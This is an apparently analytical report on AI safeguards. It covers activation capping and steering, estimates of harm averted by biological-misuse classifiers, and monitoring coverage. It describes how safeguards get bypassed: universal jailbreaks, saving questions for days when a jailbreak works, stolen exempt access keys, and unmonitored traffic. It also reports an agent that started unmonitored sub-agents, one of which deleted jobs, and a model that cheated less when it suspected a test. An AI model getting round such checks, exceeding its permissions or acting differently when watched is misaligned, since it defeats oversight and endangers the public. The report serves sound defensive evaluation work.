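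*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents capping, a method designed to keep a model in its usual character. The researchers had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the activations. They then subtracted each model's average activation across the roles from its average as its default character, the helpful Assistant. This gave a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it measures how close the model is to its usual character.

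Movement along this axis matters because some characters are more willing than the Assistant to help with harmful requests. The team gave Qwen 3 32B a role and an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. Harmful answers tended to be more common when the first answer lay further from the Assistant, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52) and the role made a large difference. A demon and an angel were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon produced more harmful answers.

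Capping changes the activations at each chosen layer as follows, where *v* is now the Assistant Axis:

*h* becomes *h* − *v* × min(*v*ᵀ*h* − τ, 0)

If the projection *v*ᵀ*h* is above the floor τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If, for example, the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, the minimum is −3 and the formula adds 3*v*, which raises the projection to 5.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The team tried different ranges of layers and four floors, and got the best results from layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The best floor was the 25th percentile of the projections in their sample of Assistant and role-play answers. Capping all 16 layers in Llama adds only about one operation for every 270,000 the model performs.

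Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to extract them. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the research. Scores held steady on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few rose slightly.

These results are promising, but the testing favored the method. The team chose the layers and the floor by their scores on the same tests and reports no check on separate prompts. Even the largest benchmark has only 1,400 questions, so chance alone can move a score by about two points. Nobody adapted the attacks to the capped model the way persistent attackers did against the Constitutional Classifiers. Capping also leaves 40% of known attacks working, so it cannot replace a classifier.

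The four benchmarks also don't test creative writing, which capping seems likely to harm. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular author's voice move a model away from the Assistant, as do emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature. Capping would counteract that shift even when nothing harmful was happening, so it could make fiction and role-play blander.

Anthropic says it developed capping because constant steering towards the Assistant risks hurting capabilities, while capping leaves most behaviour untouched. But capping may affect more behaviour than this suggests. Lu and colleagues note that their chosen floor lies close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers. If so, a good share of ordinary answers must fall below the floor, and capping would alter them, though usually only slightly.

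The case for capping is stronger in conversations that go wrong without any attack. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant persona when coding but drifted away from it in therapy-like and philosophical exchanges. In one conversation, a user had growing delusions about having awakened an AI, and Qwen told them they were not losing touch with reality. When researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen hedged appropriately. An input filter would struggle with such a case because no single message asks for anything forbidden. However, the evidence is only a few case studies, and a real user would have replied differently to the capped model.

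The experiments used open, non-frontier models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and no reasoning training. Lu and colleagues list "productionizing such interventions" among the unsolved challenges.

### Long conversations

A steered answer becomes part of the input for the next turn, and the software then steers the model again. Small distortions can therefore build up over a conversation, which single-question tests do not reveal.

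Herbster and colleagues ran 40 ten-turn conversations with simulated users in distress. Uniform compassion steering kept the model compassionate, but its answers became less coherent. The share of four-word phrases repeated within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%, whereas it stayed stable with the mirror method. In five-turn conversations about honesty, all three methods preserved coherence, although uniform steering again caused the most repetition.

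Strong steering can also lengthen answers. At twice the strength the team selected, uniform compassion steering increased the average answer from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. A lab would then pay for nearly three times as many output tokens, even though the steering computation itself is free.

Some of this damage may be avoidable. *Improving Activation Steering* presents a method that makes smaller changes inside the model's attention mechanism, the part that draws information from earlier tokens, and lets later layers absorb them. On a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reduced average coherence drift from −18.6 to −1.9. The desired trait still appeared in 93.1% of answers at the tenth turn, compared with 78% under standard steering. It is unknown whether these results hold for models a hundred times larger.

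### Where a vector stops working as intended

A vector that works on one kind of example sometimes works on others. Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty vector on MASK, a separate test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, and the target method raised Llama's honesty from 53.6% to 81.2%. The vector also worked on a copy of Llama that had become broadly dishonest after further training on risky financial advice. This is useful for a lab that updates its models often, because a vector from a trusted version might still correct a later one. The benefit does not extend to a new architecture, where developers have to search for the best layer again.

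The same vector can also generalise too far. In a version of *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors must lie to the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95%. That is an impressive result as a test of honesty, but it would be a defect for a customer who wants an opponent that can bluff.

Language is a harder problem for capping. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If the model's normal state in some language lies below the English floor, capping would constantly alter ordinary answers in that language. If it lies well above the floor, the model could drift far before capping took effect. A lab that tuned and tested a floor only in English would miss both problems.

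The effects of changing a vector's strength or combining it with another vector are also unpredictable. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each worked alone but steered the model towards an unrelated task when added together. These results show only that such behaviour is possible, and vectors made by subtracting averages may well behave better. Still, a lab cannot safely assume that half the strength gives half the effect, or that two vectors it has tested separately will work together.

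Steering can also weaken a model's refusals. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. This is the most serious side effect for a safeguard, because a vector meant to reduce one danger could increase another.

Benchmarks reveal such effects only if evaluators think to test the affected capabilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chose a steering strength that kept scores acceptable on selected benchmarks, then found losses in capabilities those benchmarks didn't cover.

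### Steering in products and in testing

There is little public evidence that any lab uses steering in a product. The clearest case is a targeted safeguard that Anthropic planned when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, to make the model less effective at helping users develop competing frontier models. *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The card listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods, and stated that users would not see them at work. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights, so it is not strictly an inference-time intervention. Because the card gave these methods only as examples, it is unclear whether a steering vector ever altered a customer's answer.

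Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The safeguard was meant to reduce capability, whereas researchers usually try to change behaviour without reducing it.

Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours and instead visibly switched such requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on 11 June. The episode suggests that customers object strongly to hidden changes in quality, though it provides little evidence about whether always-on steering is technically ready. Labs could in principle steer all their traffic unannounced, and users would find it hard to detect.

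Steering is better suited to testing, where no customer depends on the answer and a loss of fluency does little harm. Anthropic has used it in evaluations for its system cards. In one evaluation, amplifying vectors for negative emotions in a Mythos model reduced destructive tool calls. That helps explain the behaviour, but it is not an obvious thing to do in a product. Herbster and colleagues used their honesty vector to question models that developers had trained to hide a particular behaviour. With it, an investigating agent uncovered the behaviour in 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% using an earlier honesty-steering tool.

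Anthropic's recent priorities point towards reading activations more than altering them. Lindsey, who co-wrote *The Assistant Axis*, describes the team's current focus in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) as monitoring misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. When a steering system misreads activations, it changes the model's answer instead of raising a false alarm as a monitor would.

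### What a lab would have to measure

Before deploying steering, a lab can compute projections on live traffic and record how often it would have intervened and by how much, without changing any answers. Anthropic ran its classifier silently on Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way. Breaking the results down by language and type of task would show whether a floor or boundary would trigger steering on ordinary requests. If steering would alter a third of harmless Korean conversations, for example, the lab should know that before deployment.

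The lab should next measure the benefit of steering with its other safeguards running, so that it doesn't credit steering with stopping attacks that a classifier would have stopped anyway. It should also compare steering with a better system prompt and with further training, because it owns the weights and can use either. Herbster and colleagues acknowledge two earlier studies in which prompting and training worked better than steering, and attribute much of the gap to poor training examples and badly chosen layers. Steering's main advantage for a lab may be that engineers could add or remove a vector much faster than they could retrain a model, which makes it suitable for a temporary fix.

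Detecting a small capability loss takes thousands of test questions. Suppose the unsteered model answers 80% of questions correctly and the lab wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the steered and unsteered models answered different questions, each would need about 25,000. If both answered the same questions, and steering changed whether the answer was correct on 5% of them (an illustrative figure), about 4,000 would be enough. The questions should include creative writing, long conversations and agent tasks with many steps, and the lab should not use most of them to choose the vector, layer or strength. It should also record answer length, since longer answers cost more.

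Finally, the lab would have to retest its refusals and its probes on the steered model. A probe is trained on unsteered activations, so one that reads every layer would receive altered inputs from the steered layer onwards. Its scores could rise or fall. If they fell, the lost detection might outweigh the benefit of steering, and users would notice nothing unusual. The lab would have to repeat these tests whenever it changed the model, the vector or the strength, so the engineering time could easily cost more than the computation.

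## How test results become an estimate of harm averted

Tests of classifiers and steering measure what happens to prompts. A lab deciding what to deploy needs to know how much harm a safeguard prevents in the world. Four factors connect the two:

harm averted per year = *B* × *m* × *s* × (1 − *r*)

*B* is the baseline risk, and *m* is the share of it that would come from people using this particular model. The safeguard stops a share *s* of that risk over a whole project. Some of the people it stops then get help elsewhere or manage without help (substitution), so a share *r* of the harm happens anyway.

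Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline risk is 1,000 expected deaths a year, 30% of that risk would come through this model, the safeguard blocks 80% of the attempts it faces, and half of the harm from blocked attempts happens anyway. The safeguard then averts 120 deaths a year (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5), which is only 12% of the baseline risk even though it blocks most attempts.

The shares should weight each attempt by the harm it would probably cause. Skilled attackers are more likely to start an epidemic and also more likely to get past a filter, so a filter that stops 80% of attackers may avert much less than 80% of the harm.

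### Baseline risk

The most developed estimates concern biological weapons. No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, so researchers have to estimate the baseline risk from models and expert judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the nonprofit GovAI, models attacks by individuals and very small groups. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveys 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a chain of probabilities for a different kind of attacker, which thezvi sets out and criticises in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

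| Estimate | Event | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | A lone attacker's engineered virus kills at least 10,000 people | 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI can coach attackers in laboratory work and planning |
| Williams and colleagues (median expert) | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people in 2028 | 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if safeguards are also in place |
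| Anthropic, August 2026 | A well-resourced group creates a new weapon much worse than COVID-19, and someone uses or accidentally releases it | 0.0005% to 0.2% |

Because these are different events, averaging the figures would be a mistake.

Righetti's model multiplies six numbers for each type of person. For science and engineering graduates without AI, the first five are roughly as follows: there are 20 million of them, 1% could make the virus, 67% of those would not fail or be caught, 0.03 per million would try in a given year, and 20% of releases would become an epidemic. Together these give about a 0.08% chance of an epidemic each year, around half of the total for all groups. The sixth number is how many people the epidemic would kill. In the scenario with AI coaching, the share able to make the virus rises to 11%, and the share who would try doubles because more people would attempt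 a project that looks feasible. Righetti's overall results differ from the product of the central values because they come from a simulation that draws each input from a range.

Across all types of attacker, expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the 90% range for the second figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 is a median, and a lab weighing costs against benefits needs the mean, which is higher because the range has a long upper tail. If the uncertainty is log-normal, a common assumption for quantities like this, the mean is about 58,000 deaths a year, or four times the median. A lab that uses the median could therefore understate the benefit of its safeguards several times over.

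Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how many people would try. Righetti counted past cases of people pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could, and got about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. An estimate based on attempts to assassinate US presidents was about 0.1. Some forecasters Righetti surveyed gave answers as high as 100, though Righetti suspects they misread the question. Testing AI models can't narrow this range, but governments with secret intelligence might be able to.

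The survey by Williams and colleagues gives probabilities similar to those in Righetti's model, but Righetti worked on both, so the two are not independent. Forecasters also disagree widely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey of 77 forecasters by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. Its definition of the outbreak also included laboratory accidents, which a chatbot filter would do little to prevent.

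The fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, which would remove about 90% of the increase in risk from AI, is the closest thing to a published estimate of what safeguards achieve. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the survey, the experts assumed that frontier models had protection against jailbreaks, that the law required developers to keep the weights private, and that companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. A single lab's classifier is only one part of these measures, so no lab can credit its classifier with the whole reduction.

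Anthropic's estimate uses three probabilities for each potential attacker: a 1% to 10% chance of an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses or releases the weapon. Multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500 per decade, and the low ones give 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's totals are 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000, which fit if there are about ten such attackers. thezvi considers the inputs too low, partly because Anthropic itself believes that secret state weapons programmes probably exist, which would make an attempt much likelier than 10%. The chance of success should also depend on how much help AI gives. This makes the estimate hard to use for valuing a safeguard, because a lab needs to know how the risk changes when that help is removed.

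### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it. If AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by *u*, the share of those attacks that would have failed without it is 1 − 1/*u*. When *u* is 1, that share is zero, so even a perfect filter would avert no harm. In Righetti's scenario, deaths rise sevenfold, so about 86% of them depend on AI.

Anthropic measured the uplift from Claude Opus 4 by giving participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude scored 63% on average and the internet-only group 25%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.8 times for stronger protections, but it applied them even though the result was just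 below that. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.70 times.

These ratios compare marks on written plans, and a plan can earn most of the marks and still be useless. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors. Using 2.53 as *u* in the formula would therefore be wrong. Anthropic did not repeat the trial on Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its February 2026 assessment, because it reserves these expensive trials for models that might not need the stronger protections.

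A trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested practical work instead. Over eight weeks, 153 novices tried to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. All could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it.

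This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate. With so few successes in either group, a trial of this size could reliably detect only about a tripling. AI may also have helped with one task, growing human cells. Among participants who stayed for the full study, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and one of them could easily look significant by chance.

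*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial of computer-based work, including virology questions and programming tasks. The trial recruited 10 people without a scientific background and 47 with one. A trial like this can show whether AI helps novices with knowledge and analysis, but success on a computer does not show that the same person could keep cells alive in a laboratory.

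Experts have misjudged both sides of this gap. Most of the experts Williams and colleagues surveyed thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments on paper until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the Active Site result. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would succeed, but only 5% did. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%.

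A large uplift may raise the risk less than proportionally. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in the success rate only about doubled the estimated risk. An attacker would still have to want to cause an outbreak, choose a virus that spreads and avoid arrest.

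All the trials here tested models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its current models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers. A lab should treat the Active Site result as a reason to doubt that good answers translate directly into laboratory success, not as an estimate of what a late-2026 model can do.

### The share of attempts that would use this model

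There is very little evidence on *m*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers abuse of Claude that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company also tried to judge how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Such reports show that malicious people use a lab's models, but they can't be used to determine *m* because nobody knows how many similar operations used other models or escaped notice.

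A lab might start from its market share, but attackers differ from typical customers and probably care more about capability and weak safeguards than about price or convenience. The lab also has to estimate *m* as it would be without the safeguard. If attackers avoid Claude because its filters are strict, current data would show few attackers using it, and the lab could wrongly conclude that the filters are unnecessary.

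### The share stopped over a whole project

A classifier's detection rate applies to single exchanges, but Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a weapon. If each query had an independent 50% chance of getting through, the chance of 30 in a row getting through would be about one in a billion.

Real queries are not independent. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can get almost every question answered. Other attackers can rephrase a blocked question until it works. The share stopped therefore depends mainly on how many attackers can find a reliable bypass and keep using it. For example, if 10% of attackers had such a bypass, *s* could not exceed 90%, even if the classifier blocked every ordinary request.

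Anthropic originally expected that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. As of February 2026, it knew of none in more than six months. It learned of others privately and took longer to fix them than it had hoped. Gaps between working jailbreaks would disrupt a project that needs constant help, but a patient attacker could save questions for the days when a jailbreak worked.

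Anthropic concedes that someone might get enough help from one session to carry on alone, which would lower its confidence in its safeguards. thezvi finds that scenario quite plausible. An attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single good answer could solve. If so, *s* would depend much more on the detection rate for individual exchanges.

Attackers can also avoid the classifier by using an exempt account. One life sciences company can exempt up to 10,000 users, and a few hundred other users have exemptions. Anthropic also offers a version without the classifiers to US government staff with security clearances. An attacker who steals an exempt user's access key needs no jailbreak, so *s* depends partly on how well Anthropic vets and monitors these accounts.

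### What a clean test proves

Static benchmarks, which run a fixed list of attack prompts, are the weakest evidence about *s* because nobody adapts the attacks to the defence. They are inexpensive to run and repeatable, so they are useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

Bug bounties are better because participants adapt their attacks and earn money when they succeed. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025. But participants all attack the same eight questions, and someone with a good jailbreak might earn more by selling it elsewhere. Anthropic pays outside firms to search for such sales.

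Adaptive red-teaming, in which specialists keep changing their attacks in response to the defence, is probably the best test of robustness before release. According to thezvi, the August report indicates that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A month in which the bounty programme finds no jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

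Production data are the most relevant, since they come from real users and show whether the safeguards were running. But they contain only the attacks that someone detected. In February, Anthropic said it had given less priority to reviewing biological conversations after the fact because the results had not been useful enough. Such reviews are one of the few ways to find attacks that a real-time classifier missed. The self-assessment monitor Anthropic launched in June partly fills this gap.

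A test with no failures still leaves some risk. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably possible, at 95% confidence:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 60 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such trials. By the same rule, it would take about 2,000 years without an attack to show that the annual probability was below Righetti's 0.15%, so we can learn little about the baseline risk from history.

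The trials must be independent and must resemble the real threat. None of the 183 people who attacked Anthropic's first prototype succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the success rate. That bound applies to similar people with similar time and rewards. Counting each of their thousands of prompts as a separate trial would give a far lower bound, but a misleading one, because one person's prompts are variations on a few ideas.

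### The 133 million exchanges

A classifier can stop attacks only in the traffic it checks. If it checks a share *k* of attackers' traffic and stops a share *d* of the attempts in it, the share stopped overall is *k* × *d*. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of the attempts it checks. If a quarter of attackers' traffic took a route without the classifier, the overall share would fall to 71%. Raising the 95% to 99% would then add 3 percentage points, while covering the unchecked route would add 24.

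The contractor episode was a failure of coverage. For eleven months, the setting disabled biological blocking and logging for all 133 million exchanges on the platforms where outside workers give feedback on Anthropic's models. Most of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

Outside vendors had vetted the workers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat models.

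Anthropic did check coverage. In its February 2026 report, published while the gap was open, it described sending identical test prompts to its own platform and two cloud providers' platforms to confirm that all three blocked the same content. It also said it expected periods without working classifiers to be rare. But its assessment left out the feedback platforms because it had not considered them a source of risk.

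In the later search, staff read all 62 flagged transcripts from ordinary contractor work and a random 30 of the 378 flagged ones from exercises in which workers deliberately attacked the model. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both legitimate and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

By the 3/*n* rule, 30 clean transcripts in the random sample are compatible with a rate of concerning transcripts of up to about 10%, so up to about 35 of the 378 could have been concerning. This matters because an attacker could have hidden among the workers whose job was to ask dangerous questions.

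Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is probably right, given how rare such attackers are and how much help they would need. But the safeguard prevented nothing on this traffic, so the low harm was due to the absence of attackers. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of what the risk was in February from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

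It also found a second gap on the same kind of platform. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outsider's tip and contained it within 90 minutes, but that could not prevent misuse before the tip.

Coverage limits monitoring of the model's own behaviour in the same way. The security blog ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's monitors check all the output from some common internal coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in this other traffic. If 0.2% of transcripts are sampled, there would have to be about 350 bad ones for even a perfect monitor to have a 50% chance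 of seeing one.

In another incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started more agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Models that suspect a test

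For unauthorised actions by an agent, *B* depends on how often the model would misbehave in real use. Labs estimate this by putting the model in staged situations and watching what it does. If the model can tell it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use.

An Anthropic experiment that thezvi describes shows that this can happen. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating on programming tasks. When they described the task as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and its reasoning often stated that passing the test meant not cheating. A version without this training cheated about as often with or without that description.

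Suppose a lab runs 1,000 staged tests and sees no misbehaviour. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of misbehaviour. If the model suspected a test in 95% of them and, in the worst case, always behaved well when it did, only 50 tests would be informative, and the bound would rise to about 6%. Anthropic argues that awareness of testing only partly undermines its alignment assessments, but thezvi replies that awareness would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned, and safety tests exist to detect such models.

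A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts evidence about human attackers less, because a separate classifier scores text the same way whether or not the main model suspects a test. The main model could still refuse more readily during red-teaming than in ordinary use, which would make the whole system look more robust than it is. Labs can partly reduce this problem by measuring behaviour in real traffic, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, but they can measure only the behaviour their monitors detect.

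### Substitution

When a filter stops someone, the harm it averts depends on that person's next-best option. If *p* is the chance of success with the unguarded model and *q* the chance with the next-best help, then:

*r* = *q* ÷ *p*

In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%. If graduates blocked by the filter had only the internet, *r* would be 1/11, or 9%, and the filter would avert most of the harm. If a freely available model raised the share to 6% (an illustrative figure), *r* would be 6/11, or 55%. If the alternative were equally good, *r* would be 100% and the filter would avert no harm.

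In their uplift trials, both Anthropic and Active Site compared people using AI with people using only the internet. To help a lab decide whether to deploy a filter, a trial should give the control group the best unfiltered model that attackers can get, as well as the internet. The measured uplift would then account for attackers switching to that model. Without such a control group, a trial probably overstates what one lab's filter achieves.

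Substitution may be common. Anthropic notes that many publicly known jailbreaks work on most current models that lack classifiers like its own. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. One blogger complains on ai.rud.is that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users while GLM 5.3, a Chinese model the blogger considers equally capable, is freely available. That opinion is about hacking ability, and the models may differ more in biology.

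Some blocked attackers will nevertheless give up. Righetti cites research suggesting that terrorists are often poor strategists, and a person who has failed with one tool may not look for a better one. Running a large open model also takes money and some technical skill. These obstacles are likely to stop impulsive individuals more often than organised groups, so the share of people stopped again exceeds the share of harm averted.

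Substitution also changes over time. If an open-weight model matches a lab's model nine months after release, the filter averts harm mainly during those nine months. A filter therefore averts more harm on the world's most capable model than on a model with many equals, and it averts less as competitors catch up.

The value of one lab's filter also depends on what other labs do. If every other strong model is unguarded, *r* is close to 1. If all strong models but one have good filters, adding a filter to the last one removes the only easy option. Each lab could correctly conclude from the others' weak safeguards that its own filter would avert little harm, and leave it out, even though filters at all the labs together could avert a great deal. Anthropic reports both the risk its own models add and the risk if the whole industry behaved as it does, so readers can at least see this difference.

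### Which uncertainty matters most

The estimate is a product of four factors, so their uncertainties compound. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI is roughly a factor of 16 either way. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's estimates of *m*, 1 − *r* and *s* could also be wrong by factors of 3, 5 and 1.5 respectively. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 30.

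Knowing *s* exactly would leave that factor almost unchanged, at just under 30, whereas knowing the extent of substitution exactly would lower it to about 20. Labs publish far more about how well their classifiers resist attack than about what blocked attackers would do next. Red-teaming is still worth paying for because it finds weaknesses that engineers can fix, which raises *s*. But an uplift trial whose control group uses the best open-weight model would do more to improve a lab's estimate of the harm it averts.

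## What a safeguard costs the lab and its users

A safeguard's costs are easier to estimate than the harm it prevents, because most of them recur every day in ordinary traffic. But labs publish monetary figures for few of these costs.

| Cost | When it arises | How to price it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Every exchange | Compute overhead × inference spending |
| Delay | Every exchange, or only those that get a second check | Time waited × value of the user's time |
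| Wrongly blocked work | Each false positive | Number of blocks × time or value lost per block |
| Lost capability | Every exchange the safeguard alters | Extra attempts needed, or the price gap between a better and a worse model |
| Development | Once, and partly again for each new model | Salaries and training, plus profit lost if the release has to wait |
| Upkeep | Every year, whatever the traffic | Salaries, bounties and retraining |
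| Human review | Each flag that staff read | Minutes per flag × wage |
| Departing customers | When they leave | Lost profit for the lab, the trouble of switching for society |

The examples below use a hypothetical lab that spends $10 billion a year on inference and handles a billion exchanges a day, which is about 2.7 cents per exchange.

### The computing bill

The nearest published figure for a lab's inference spending comes from Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.286 billion. Training also uses a lot of computing, so the figure is better treated as a ceiling on inference spending than as an estimate. If, for illustration, half went to inference, the annual rate would be about $9 billion.

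For the illustrative lab, the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would cost $2.37 billion a year. The roughly 1% overhead of the newer cascade would cost about $100 million a year, or less than 0.03 cents per exchange.

These estimates assume that the lab can buy more computing at the price it already pays. If its chips are fully in use, the safeguard displaces paying customers, and the lab loses the revenue they would have brought in. If inference costs the lab $10 billion and brings in $20 billion, a 1% overhead would lose it almost $200 million in sales. A shortage is plausible, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

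### Delay

How long a user waits depends on when a check runs as well as how long it takes. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token answer at 50 tokens a second and a check takes half a second. If the lab checks the whole answer before showing it, the user sees nothing for 20.5 seconds. If it checks the answer in batches of 25 tokens, the user can start reading after about one second, and the later checks run while the model is still writing. But if a later batch is blocked, the user has already read the earlier ones. Batches also save little time for an agent that needs a complete tool call before it can act.

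A check on the input can run while the model prepares its answer, so it adds delay only if it takes longer than the model needs to produce its first token. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 took 108 seconds to produce its first token. A nine-second check would add no delay in that case, but it would add eight and a half seconds in a product that starts answering after half a second.

A guardrail that reasons before it judges can realistically take nine seconds to give a verdict, because every sentence of reasoning adds delay. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one called ARBITER, which writes the strongest harmless interpretation of a request, then the strongest harmful one, then a comparison of the two, before giving its verdict.

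The same researchers later built a faster version, LR-GUARD, which replaces the written reasoning with 32 special tokens that the model processes together in a single pass. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports timings for both versions on one Nvidia H100 chip. The batch totals in the table are calculated from the paper's averages. The F1 score accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, and the best possible score is 100.

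| | ARBITER | LR-GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 9.36 s | 0.07 s |
| Fifty at a time, average per request | 0.56 s | 0.025 s |
| Fifty at a time, whole batch | about 28 s | about 1.2 s |
| F1 score on the same test set | 89.1 | 88.9 |

Processing requests in batches lowers the cost of each, but a user may have to wait for the whole batch. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, using ARBITER to check a billion requests a day would cost about $2.8 billion a year if they were checked one at a time and $170 million in batches of fifty. LR-GUARD would cost about $7.5 million a year in batches. Actual costs would be higher because real prompts are often much longer than test prompts. The timings also cover only the verdict, and a single request takes about half a second when LR-GUARD adds a structured explanation.

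Average delay can be a misleading measure of a cascade. If ARBITER were the second check and received 5.5% of traffic, the average delay would be about half a second, even though most users would notice no delay and about one in 18 would wait more than nine seconds. Agents are especially likely to encounter slow checks because they make many calls. If 1% of checks are slow, an agent that makes 200 checked tool calls has an 87% chance of encountering at least one.

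A lab can estimate the cost of delay by multiplying the time users lose by what that time is worth. A tenth of a second on each of a billion daily exchanges adds up to about 28,000 hours a day. At $30 an hour, that is about $300 million a year, three times the cascade's computing bill. This estimate is probably too high, because people rarely lose anything from a pause they don't notice, and many exchanges run with nobody watching. Delays of several seconds should be counted at the full hourly rate.

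### Wrong refusals

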